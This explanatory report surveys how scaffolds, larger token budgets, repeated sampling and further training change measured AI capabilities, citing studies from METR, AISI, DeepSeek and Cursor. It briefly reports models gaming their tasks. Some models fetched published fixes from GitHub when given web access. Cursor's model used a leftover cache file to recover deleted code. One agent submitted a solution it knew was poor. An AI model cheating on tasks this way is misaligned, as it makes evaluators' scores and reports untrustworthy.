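In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, the independent researcher Jason Starace tried to isolate the scaffold by giving five models the same 139 questions. GAIA is a test of general assistant work, such as finding facts on the web and reading files, and Starace used its two easier levels. He published his predictions in advance, ran every question three times and compared these scaffolds:

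- ReAct, in which the model alternates between deciding what to do next and doing it with a tool.
- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which the model takes turns at planning, carrying out the plan and judging whether the answer is good enough.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan without using tools and then follows it in a fresh conversation.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Level 2, the harder of the two levels. A software fault ended 314 runs early. The last two columns show the gap between the best and worst scaffolds, first with those runs counted as wrong and then with them left out. The gaps are based on unrounded scores.

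| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap, all runs | Gap, faulty runs left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 43 | 22 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 62 | 60 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 70 | 66 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69 | 75 | 86 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 | 6 | 6 |

The headline 28-point gap for Opus depends on excluding the faulty runs. The fault affected only Anthropic's models under the two planning scaffolds. It occurred after the software trimmed earlier web pages from the conversation, which suggests that the runs were long and the questions hard. Excluding them may therefore make the planning scaffolds look better than they are, and the true gap for Opus is probably between 14 and 28 points.

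The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a full web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Starace had intended to give all three the same tools, and he acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct measure the combined effect of tools and procedure. The two planning scaffolds shared the same tools, and their scores for Opus differed by only 1.3 points when the faulty runs were excluded, so the tools may explain much of the Opus gap. But the same two scaffolds differed by 11 points for Gemini and 26 for Haiku, so the procedure alone can make a large difference. For Haiku, part of the effect was harmful, since the model did worse with a separate planning stage than with plain ReAct.

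### A hundredfold difference in cost

A scaffold can also change the cost of a correct answer. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared these costs in 2026 using data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which publishes the accuracy and cost of 18 models on a range of tests. The leaderboard usually runs each model in a general-purpose scaffold and in one designed for the particular test. In some cases, models reached the same accuracy in the specialised scaffold at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so the largest saving from changing the scaffold was equivalent to about two years of algorithmic progress.

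These are the extreme cases. On a test of scientific programming, the specialised scaffold made every model cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, changing the scaffold improved some models but made others less accurate, more expensive or both. After adjusting for price and test difficulty, Gundlach and colleagues found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model.

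That result depends heavily on the general-purpose scaffold, which makes the model write Python code for every action, even a web search. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that, on the same leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 percent in SWE-agent, a scaffold for software tasks, and 34 percent in the general-purpose one. GPT-5's score fell from 46 to 12 percent. These drops suggest that the general-purpose scaffold hindered the models. Gundlach and colleagues say that a baseline without any tools would have made many of the other scaffolds look far better.

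### Where another scaffold made little difference

Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into their own coding scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026 METR tested whether these beat other scaffolds on its "time horizon" measure, which is roughly the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. It compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a simple loop, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, METR's own scaffold, in which copies of the model propose several next actions and rate them.

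To allow for chance, METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the resamples, so neither had a clear advantage. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent, which suggests Codex may be worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

People mostly use the commercial products interactively and check the work along the way, but METR's tasks have no user. The transcripts suggest that this is why the products had no advantage. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more if the user wanted. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan to the end, found that the solution was poor and submitted it anyway. METR also acknowledged that its connections to both products were rough, and that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might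 have done better in Codex.

METR's comparison covered only two models. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that offers only a command line. They also repeated runs with the same model and scaffold, which most earlier studies had not done. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run typically changed 13 percent of the outcomes, from pass to fail or the reverse. Changing the scaffold also changed 13 percent, and changing the model changed 26 percent.

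No scaffold was consistently best. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons. For some models, costs varied more than the number of tasks solved. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per task in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in solved tasks, partly because Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

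Liu and Han kept the models offline because, in early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71 percent of attempts. This matters to any test of tools, because web access would have raised the scores without making the models any better at repairing software.

On longer work, the scaffold may affect how reliably a model performs more than the best result it achieves. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tests three models in three scaffolds on 36 AI research tasks, with three attempts at each task. The average of each model's best attempts differed by at most 0.035 between scaffolds, while the average over all attempts differed by up to 0.055, for the model Kimi-K2.7-Code.

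### Why the studies disagree

How much a better scaffold adds depends largely on what it replaces. Most of the baselines in Davidson and colleagues' review were models that answered without tools or intermediate steps. METR's ReAct already lets a model use tools, see the results and try again, so Claude Code had much less to add. Liu and Han cite an extreme case from Zheng and colleagues, in which one scaffold scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4 percent with a complete one. Under METR's guidelines, most of the extra failures with the minimal connection would probably count as spurious.

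The largest gains therefore seem to come from the first setup that works properly, and later improvements add much less. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold on a fixed model and found no significant rise in the score, although token use nearly doubled. Growth in old oil fields slows in a similar way. A new kind of scaffold could still start another round of gains, as a new recovery method could in an oil field.

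How much a tool or scaffold adds also depends on the task. A calculator helps with arithmetic but not with translation. A separate round of checking is valuable for a written proof because the model gets no other signal that a step is wrong. It probably adds less for a coding agent, which can find errors by running its program. In Liu and Han's spreadsheet tests, no two scaffolds differed by more than 2 points.

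A scaffold may also do work that the model could do itself. Starace switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money, which may have made the planning scaffolds more useful than they normally would be. When Liu and Han turned off reasoning in one Qwen model, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in the other two scaffolds. Changing one model setting can therefore change how scaffolds rank.

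Some models also work better in particular scaffolds. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office-style tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92 percent in Claude Code and 70 percent in Codex, while GLM-5.1 scored between 78 and 79 percent in all four scaffolds. Training may explain why a model does better in one scaffold than another. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust the two together, though they cannot confirm this from their data. Thangarajah and colleagues, cited by Liu and Han, provide more direct evidence. They found that models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another.

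But a developer's own scaffold is not always the best for its models. GPT-5.5 did better on PolyWorkBench in the Hermes scaffold than in OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Opus 5.5 had no clear advantage in Claude Code in Liu and Han's tests. Some apparent mismatches between model and scaffold also have simple technical causes. Qwen3.8-27B solved 8 to 9 points fewer tasks in OpenCode than in the other scaffolds, probably because OpenCode does not prompt a model to continue when a long response gets cut off. With a higher limit on response length, the model passed 99 of 146 attempts at the affected tasks instead of 86, although that difference could be due to chance.

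Chance accounts for some of the smaller gaps too. Bjarnason and colleagues, also cited by Liu and Han, ran unchanged setups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, and the scores varied by 2.2 to 6 points. In one of Liu and Han's runs, a DeepSeek model did 3.4 points worse in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, which looked statistically significant. Over two runs, the difference shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant. Many published comparisons have only one run, so a reported gain of two or three points may be luck. Chance is much less likely to explain gaps of 20 or 30 points.

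### Do stronger models depend less on the scaffold?

Starace predicted that the choice of scaffold would matter more for weaker models. The three Claude models fit this prediction on GAIA's easier questions, with the faulty runs left out. The gap between scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, the weakest, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the prediction failed, because Opus had the largest gap. Starace offers two explanations and cannot choose between them. A poor scaffold may waste more of a strong model's ability when the task is difficult, or Opus may have been so close to the maximum score on the easy questions that its scores had little room to differ.

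On SWE-bench Verified, the gap between scaffolds has narrowed over several generations of models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of published results, reports scores from 23.2 to 38.8 percent for GPT-4o in different scaffolds, and from 33.6 to 53.6 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together, the range was only 73.2 to 77.6 percent. With Opus 4.5, mini-SWE-agent, which is roughly 100 lines of Python, did almost as well as a far more elaborate system.

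The measured effect of scaffolds can also depend on how testers count success. *Harness-Bench* (2026) covers ten models, seven scaffolds and 274 tasks. With a looser pass mark, models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds, with a correlation of −0.73. When only full marks counted as success, the correlation was +0.16, close to no relationship.

A test cannot show how much tools, prompts and scaffolds add if the model already passes nearly all of it. Claude Opus 5.5 passed between 93 and 95 percent of the 391 SWE-bench tasks it completed in all three of Liu and Han's scaffolds, so even a perfect scaffold could have added only about 7 points.

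## How much more can a model do when it may spend more?

Testers can also keep the scaffold fixed and let the model use more tokens on each attempt. Cost matters here much as price does for oil reserves, since an ability that appears only after ten dollars' worth of tokens is of little use to someone who can pay one dollar. A model may also fail simply because it used up its inference budget.

### Fifty million tokens

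Until recently the limit rarely mattered much, because models tended to lose track of long tasks and a larger budget mostly just increased the cost. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported with the security company Irregular that this had changed for cybersecurity tasks.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes the experiment, in which AISI and Irregular each ran a subset of their private tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step by the model. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so both used software that let it keep track of a longer history.

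Success rates kept rising as the budgets grew, and newer models gained more than older ones. For about 8 percent of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further point took more tokens than the last. If a doubling adds four points, for example, going from 1 to 2 million tokens takes an extra million, but going from 25 to 50 million takes an extra 25 million for the same gain.

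Single runs were still cheap, costing AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 for easy tasks to $20 for most hard ones, and approached $100 for a few. The expense comes from repeating runs. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks cost about $3,550 for one model.

AISI also gave a hypothetical example in which a model's success rate rises from 5 percent at 2 million tokens to 30 percent at 50 million. Its actual samples were large enough to show that success rose with the token budget but too small to give precise rates, and AISI could not fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

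AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, estimates how a larger token budget affects time horizons. It uses an 80 percent horizon, based on tasks that a model completes four times out of five instead of half the time. One recent model's horizon on cybersecurity tasks rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. Among models released over the previous year, the upward trend in horizons was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget.

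A fixed token limit restricts models most on long tasks. AISI looked for the fewest tokens any model had used to solve each of 78 cybersecurity tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. A task that takes a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens, though this varied a lot.

### Where larger budgets stop helping

The gains vary much more outside cybersecurity. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covers six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five other tests, with one simple scaffold and budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens. The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget went beyond the largest that testers normally use.

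| Test | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
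| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. All the scores are also somewhat inflated, because the models could submit many answers and McFadyen and colleagues counted the best one. When they counted only the first or last answer in runs where the model got no feedback, scores fell on most of the tests.

Scores on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro rose little, partly because the usual budgets were already large. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25 percent. As with scaffolds, the size of the gain depends on the starting point. But on HealthBench, where the usual budget is tiny, a budget 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running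 a program, and a model cannot test medical advice that way.

On METR's software tasks, by contrast, larger budgets have sometimes added little. In November 2025 METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget up to then, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that raising Claude Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its result. METR also noticed that some models' scores jumped just before the budget ran out, because the scaffold reminded them to submit an answer, so a late rise in scores does not always mean that more tokens would help.

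Even in cybersecurity, a larger budget does not help every model. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model gained almost nothing from a much larger budget on *Cybench*, a public set of security tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on the same tasks rose with spending, though unevenly. On a test of defensive work, however, Claude Opus 4.8 got the top score at a relatively low cost, and more expensive runs did not reliably do better.

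### The cost of one success

A success rate leaves out what the attempts cost. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* therefore proposes reporting a second figure:

expected cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

A model that succeeds in 1 percent of attempts at $1 each has an expected cost of $100 per success. On one of Irregular's tasks, a model succeeded 1.7 percent of the time at an average of $3.81 per attempt, or $224 per success. Successful attempts averaged only $2.87 because they stopped once the task was done, so nearly all the money went to failed attempts. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) defines the same ratio of cost per attempt to success rate for a single problem, and treats the cost as infinite if the model never succeeds.

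The figure is an average, and the actual cost can vary greatly with luck. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, there is a 37 percent chance that 100 attempts will all fail.

Cost per success also depends on the spending limit the tester sets. In this invented example, a model makes 100 attempts to repair a set of accounts at each of five limits. For simplicity, every attempt spends the full amount allowed.

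| Limit per attempt | Successes in 100 attempts | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2 | $100 | $50 |
| $2 | 10 | $200 | $20 |
| $4 | 25 | $400 | $16 |
| $8 | 35 | $800 | $23 |
| $16 | 40 | $1,600 | $40 |

With a $1 limit, most attempts end before the model has made much progress, so the few successes are expensive. Raising the limit from $2 to $4 costs another $200 and brings 15 more successes, at about $13 each. That is less than the previous average of $20 per success, so the average falls, reaching its minimum at $4. Raising the limit from $4 to $8 brings ten more successes at $40 each, and the average rises. By then much of the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong beyond repair.

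AISI and Irregular found curves of this shape on their difficult tasks. AISI suggests that testers use the dip to choose a budget, but testers who choose the cheapest budget may miss part of what the model can do. Here, a tester who stopped at $4 would record a 25 percent success rate and miss the 40 percent. Irregular also wants testers to state how much they spent on tasks that no model solved, since a failure after $10,000 is much stronger evidence than a failure after $2.

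### Many tries at the same task

Someone with $16 to spend on the accounts could also make four $4 attempts instead of one $16 attempt. If each $4 attempt independently has a 25 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68 percent, compared with 40 percent for the single $16 attempt. In general, if each of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

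Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the formula cannot be applied to an average score. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct attempt each of 300 real software bugs up to 250 times. The model fixed 15.9 percent of them with one try and 56 percent with 250. If it had had a 15.9 percent chance of fixing every bug on each try, 30 tries would have been enough to fix more than 99 percent of them. It must have had almost no chance on many of the bugs it never fixed.

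METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a similar split. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where more tries would help.

When extra tries help, they can cost less than a single try with a stronger model. In Brown and colleagues' comparison, five tries with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6 percent of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while one try with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model at the time, fixed 26.7 percent for $51.

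But a correct answer among 250 wrong ones is useful only if someone can find it. For software, a program can run tests on every attempt and keep one that passes. Brown and colleagues also tried mathematics word problems, which had no such checker. As the number of tries rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems a small Llama model got right at least once rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. But when they selected answers by majority vote or with a second model that scored them, the largest improvement from any method over the same range was from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

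McFadyen and colleagues measured the value of a checker more directly by telling models, in half the runs, whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, being able to answer again added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The feedback made less difference on SWE-Bench Pro, where the models could run code for themselves and being able to answer again added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it.

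Many short attempts are not always better than one long one, even with a reliable checker. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) found that separate attempts can beat one long agent run for the same money, because the run's cost grows faster than its length as its history accumulates. McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed number of tokens among ten attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The average score rose from 42 to 61 percent on Humanity's Last Exam but only from 63 to 65 percent on FrontierMath, where three of the newer models did worse, apparently because they made better use of one long attempt.

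### How much do single-run scores miss?

Most published scores come from one model with one try at each question. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimated what these scores leave out by running 21 models ten times on each question in 16 tests. They compared the best single model on each test with several ways of combining the models.

| Method | Average score | Average cut in errors | Average cost per question |
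|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one try | 82.4% | none | $0.17 |
| Best model for each question, chosen in advance | 88.8% | 54% | $0.08 |
| All 21 models, one try each, best answer kept | 91.7% | 66% | $0.93 |
| All 21 models, ten tries each, best answer kept | 95.2% | 82% | $9.34 |

The paper's subtitle, *Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance*, is misleading because 82 percent is the average cut in errors, while the average score rose by only 12.8 points. This gain took 210 answers per question and cost 55 times as much as using the best single model. Fowler and colleagues think a more efficient procedure, such as stopping at the first correct answer, could achieve the same gains for less.

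Choosing a model in advance raises a statistical problem, because the model with the best record on a question over ten tries may just have been lucky. If 21 people each toss a fair coin ten times, there is a 69 percent chance that at least one gets eight or more heads. Fowler and colleagues corrected for this in two ways. They extrapolated from how the apparent advantage shrank as the number of tries grew, and they built a statistical model of question difficulty and each model's strengths. The correction lowered the average score only slightly, from 89.4 to 88.8 percent, but on one programming test it lowered the score from 53.6 to 49.1 percent.

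The bigger assumption is a perfect selector. The 54 percent figure requires someone to know beforehand which model is most likely to get each question right. The 66 and 82 percent figures require a free judge that never makes a mistake. That is fairly realistic for code with thorough tests, but on a multiple-choice question such a judge effectively reveals the answer, since 210 tries will usually include every option. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason.

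Selectors that people can use in practice do much worse. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) found that several of them, including the commercial service OpenRouter, did no better than always using the best single model. METR made a similar calculation for its software tasks by picking the best agent for each task after seeing the results. This hypothetical combination had a time horizon of about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 40 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR did not think anyone could build an agent that came close with only one attempt per task.

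Fowler and colleagues' figures are therefore an upper limit on what a group of models could do with ideal selection, not an estimate of the unused ability in any one model. Brown and colleagues' repeated tries are better evidence of that.

### When prices fall

Suppose a bookkeeper would repair the accounts in the invented example for $10. The model can do the work, but its cheapest success costs $16, so nobody would use it. If the price of tokens halves, a success costs $8 and the model becomes the cheaper choice, although its weights, scaffold and success rate have not changed. In petroleum terms, a contingent resource has become a reserve, as the second project's barrels did when the oil price rose.

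Lower prices also make larger token budgets affordable. If tokens fell to a quarter of their original price, $4 would pay for an attempt that used to cost $16, and the success rate for $4 would rise from 25 to 40 percent. Irregular gives the example of a task that costs $500 to solve today and might cost $50 in a year. It recommends that testers either retest regularly or report token counts so that readers can work out the cost at new prices.

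More reasoning at each step can also lower the total cost. In *OpenRUA* (2026), where AI agents control robots, a higher reasoning setting made GPT-6 Astra write more at each turn but cut the average cost of an attempt from $11.80 to $10.00.

Switching models saved much more. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest token prices of the three Claude models tested, but it succeeded only 24 percent of the time and cost $93.30 per success. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 75 percent of the time at $11.20 per success. Switching made the job cheaper but did not increase what Sonnet 5 could do, just as finding a new oil field does not add to the reserves of an old one.

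## How much does further training add to an existing model?

Developers can also keep training an existing model, which changes its weights, while scaffolds and larger budgets mostly do not. In March 2024 METR published a study of OpenAI's GPT-4 that measured the effects of further training and of better scaffolds on the same set of tasks.

### GPT-4 before and after OpenAI's training

METR tested three versions of GPT-4, which were the model after pre-training alone, the first public release, and an update from June 2023. It ran all three in the same basic scaffold, which offered only a command line and Python. METR then improved the scaffold for the June version by switching to OpenAI's chat format and adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate scaffold, GPT-4 generated eight possible actions at every step, and a second copy, which METR had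 fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, selected one.

The 195 tasks included building a small web server, repairing a faulty computer system and answering graduate-level science questions with web access. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens. Success rates had levelled off by that point, so the limit probably did not reduce the agents' scores.

The base model succeeded 5 percent of the time and the June version 30 percent. That gain was about as large as the one METR got by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold. METR's own improvements raised the score to 38 percent, but the increase from 30 percent was not statistically significant, and both figures had a margin of error of 6 points. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it competently to work as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for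 improvement.

METR listed reasons why its estimates might be too high. It chose tasks of about the right difficulty for these agents, and it kept some groups of tasks only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent succeeded on some of the tasks in them. These choices probably exaggerated the differences between the agents. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the 5 percent may partly reflect poor prompting.

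The estimates might also be too low. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, without full access to the weights, and it left out obvious techniques such as fine-tuning the agent on human demonstrations. Its tasks may have been close to what OpenAI had already trained the model to do, so more improvement might remain on dangerous tasks, which were probably further from that training.

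Later work shows how much the prompt can affect a base model's results. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) evaluated four base models with between 1.7 and 4 billion weights on seven tests. It ran each model with a plain prompt and with a prompt that included solved examples, and compared the results with those of the post-trained version its developer had released.

| Test | Base, plain prompt | Base, solved examples | Official post-trained version |
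|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5% | 1.7% | 85.0% |
| Writing Python functions | 12.8% | 31.5% | 71.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5% | 22.6% | 36.2% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7% | 5.1% | 29.2% |
| Weighted average of all seven tests | 7.5% | 18.1% | 51.1% |

On average, the better prompt closed about a quarter of the gap between the base models and the official versions, and on the science questions it closed half. Random guessing would have scored 25 percent on those questions, but with the plain prompt the base models often failed to answer in the required format.

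Solved examples hardly helped with function calling, in which a model must write an exact command for another program. A scaffold that accepts commands in a looser format can help more. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave eight base models such a scaffold and a simple prompt. The models' average success rate on one try rose from 5.6 to 15.6 percent on a multi-step test of function calling.

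METR's 5 percent was therefore probably too low, although small open models are an imperfect guide to GPT-4. If better prompting had closed a quarter of the gap for GPT-4 too, OpenAI's training would still account for about 19 points, more than twice what METR's scaffolds added.

### Rewarding correct answers

From late 2024, developers began to publish much larger gains from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from its own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and repeated these steps 10,400 times:

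1. Take 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics, coding or logic.
2. Have the model write 16 answers to each, with its reasoning before the final answer.
3. Have a program reward each answer for being correct and for following the required format.
4. Compare each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same question.
5. Adjust the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write the better answers and less likely to write the worse ones.

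The comparison in step 4 produces a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward for the question) ÷ standard deviation of those rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success changes the weights more than a common one. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore works only on problems that the model already solves at least occasionally.

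DeepSeek gave the model no human solutions to copy. During training its answers grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and it increasingly checked its own steps and tried other approaches. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition with numerical answers, its score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent with one try per question. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised the score to 86.7 percent.

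That 62-point rise reflects both new weights and more computing power per answer. Late in the training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and answers got much longer and the score jumped. The base model might also have scored higher than 15.6 percent with better prompting, as METR's might have.

DeepSeek achieved much less on tasks it could not check quickly and reliably. Software tests take a long time to run, so it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering and saw no huge improvement there over its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. To grade writing, it would have needed another model, and the model in training can learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses. DeepSeek therefore used human-made examples for such tasks and limited the reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

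Later stages of training, which used broader data, improved different skills. Scores rose from 46.6 to 83.3 percent on a test of following instructions and from 12.2 to 53.3 percent on a programming test called Aider-Polyglot. The AIME score rose only slightly, from 77.9 to 79.8 percent.

### Training on a few examples

DeepSeek's 10,400 steps used about 5.3 million answers. Once a model can reason well, other developers may need very little of its written reasoning to fine-tune their own models. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on 29 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 gave the 32-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Instruct much of the benefit of reasoning training. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights gained little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting the text of such solutions.

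One possible explanation is that the larger model had more weights for the training to adjust. The researchers tested this with a rank-1 adapter, which freezes the original weights and adds a small correction to each table of weights. The correction to each weight is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. A table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns holds 25 million weights, but its correction needs only 10,000 numbers. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) describes an adapter of this kind for the 32-billion-weight model, trained on 1,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions with a single eight-chip machine. The adapter had under 10 million adjustable numbers, less than 0.03 percent of the number of weights in the model. The large model still improved substantially, so having more weights to adjust cannot be the whole explanation.

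Small models may just need more examples. In *The Valley of Code Reasoning*, He, Shafique and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on a larger model's solutions to competitive programming problems. As the number of solutions grew, the models' scores first fell and then rose, and eventually each doubling of the data added more than the one before. A tester who stopped too early could easily conclude that training did not work on these models.

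The figure of 29 examples also understates the work involved, because somebody first had to train a model that could write them. A small amount of training may also improve only a narrow skill. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, points out that a few thousand examples can change a model's style and raise its scores on some chat tests without improving harder abilities.

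In *PostTrainBench*, Rank and colleagues gave AI agents ten hours on one chip to train a base model for a single test. One agent raised Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89 percent on function calling, compared with 67 percent for Google's own post-trained version, which was trained for many uses. But across all the models and tests, the best agent averaged only 23.2 percent, or 27.9 percent in a later version of the paper, while the official post-trained models averaged 51.1 percent.

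### Training the same model again

The clearest recent case comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor further trained Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot, for programming. Cursor first continued the pre-training on a large amount of data, mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks in its own scaffold. The table compares the resulting model, Composer 2, with Kimi K2.5, giving both Kimi K2.5's scores in Cursor's scaffold and the scores Moonshot reported.

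| Test | Kimi K2.5, Cursor's scaffold | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | none | 61.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 50.8% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% |

The improvement was 25 points on CursorBench, Cursor's own test, but less than 1 point on SWE-bench Multilingual, using Moonshot's figure. CursorBench consists of tasks from the company's engineers, with brief requests that typically require changing 181 lines of code, compared with fewer than 12 in SWE-bench Multilingual. Cursor had also trained Composer 2 in the scaffold used for the test, so part of the 25 points may come from familiarity with it.

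In May 2026 Cursor made Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, or saved set of weights, that it had used for Composer 2. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, it trained the new model on 25 times as many artificially created tasks. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 79.8 percent on SWE-bench Multilingual. The first round of training had therefore left room for at least 6 more points on a public test of a very common kind of task. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents.

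This improvement took a lot of compute. The Decoder reports that 85 percent of the compute budget went to the additional training. If that budget includes Moonshot's original training, Cursor used nearly six times as much compute as Moonshot had. The fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues reviewed used far less compute relative to the original training.

Cursor also had to watch for cheating. In some training tasks, it removed a feature from a program and rewarded the model for rebuilding it. The model once found a leftover cache file and used it to work out part of the deleted code.

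The same reinforcement learning can add more to one model than to another. Cursor gave three versions of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of extra pre-training on code, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) found that separate training runs on one base model tend to fix the same problems, which are specific to that base model.

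The size of the gain also depends on how many tries the model gets. *KARL* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to teach the model GLM 4.5 Air to search for information. With two tries per question, the trained model did better than the original did with sixteen.

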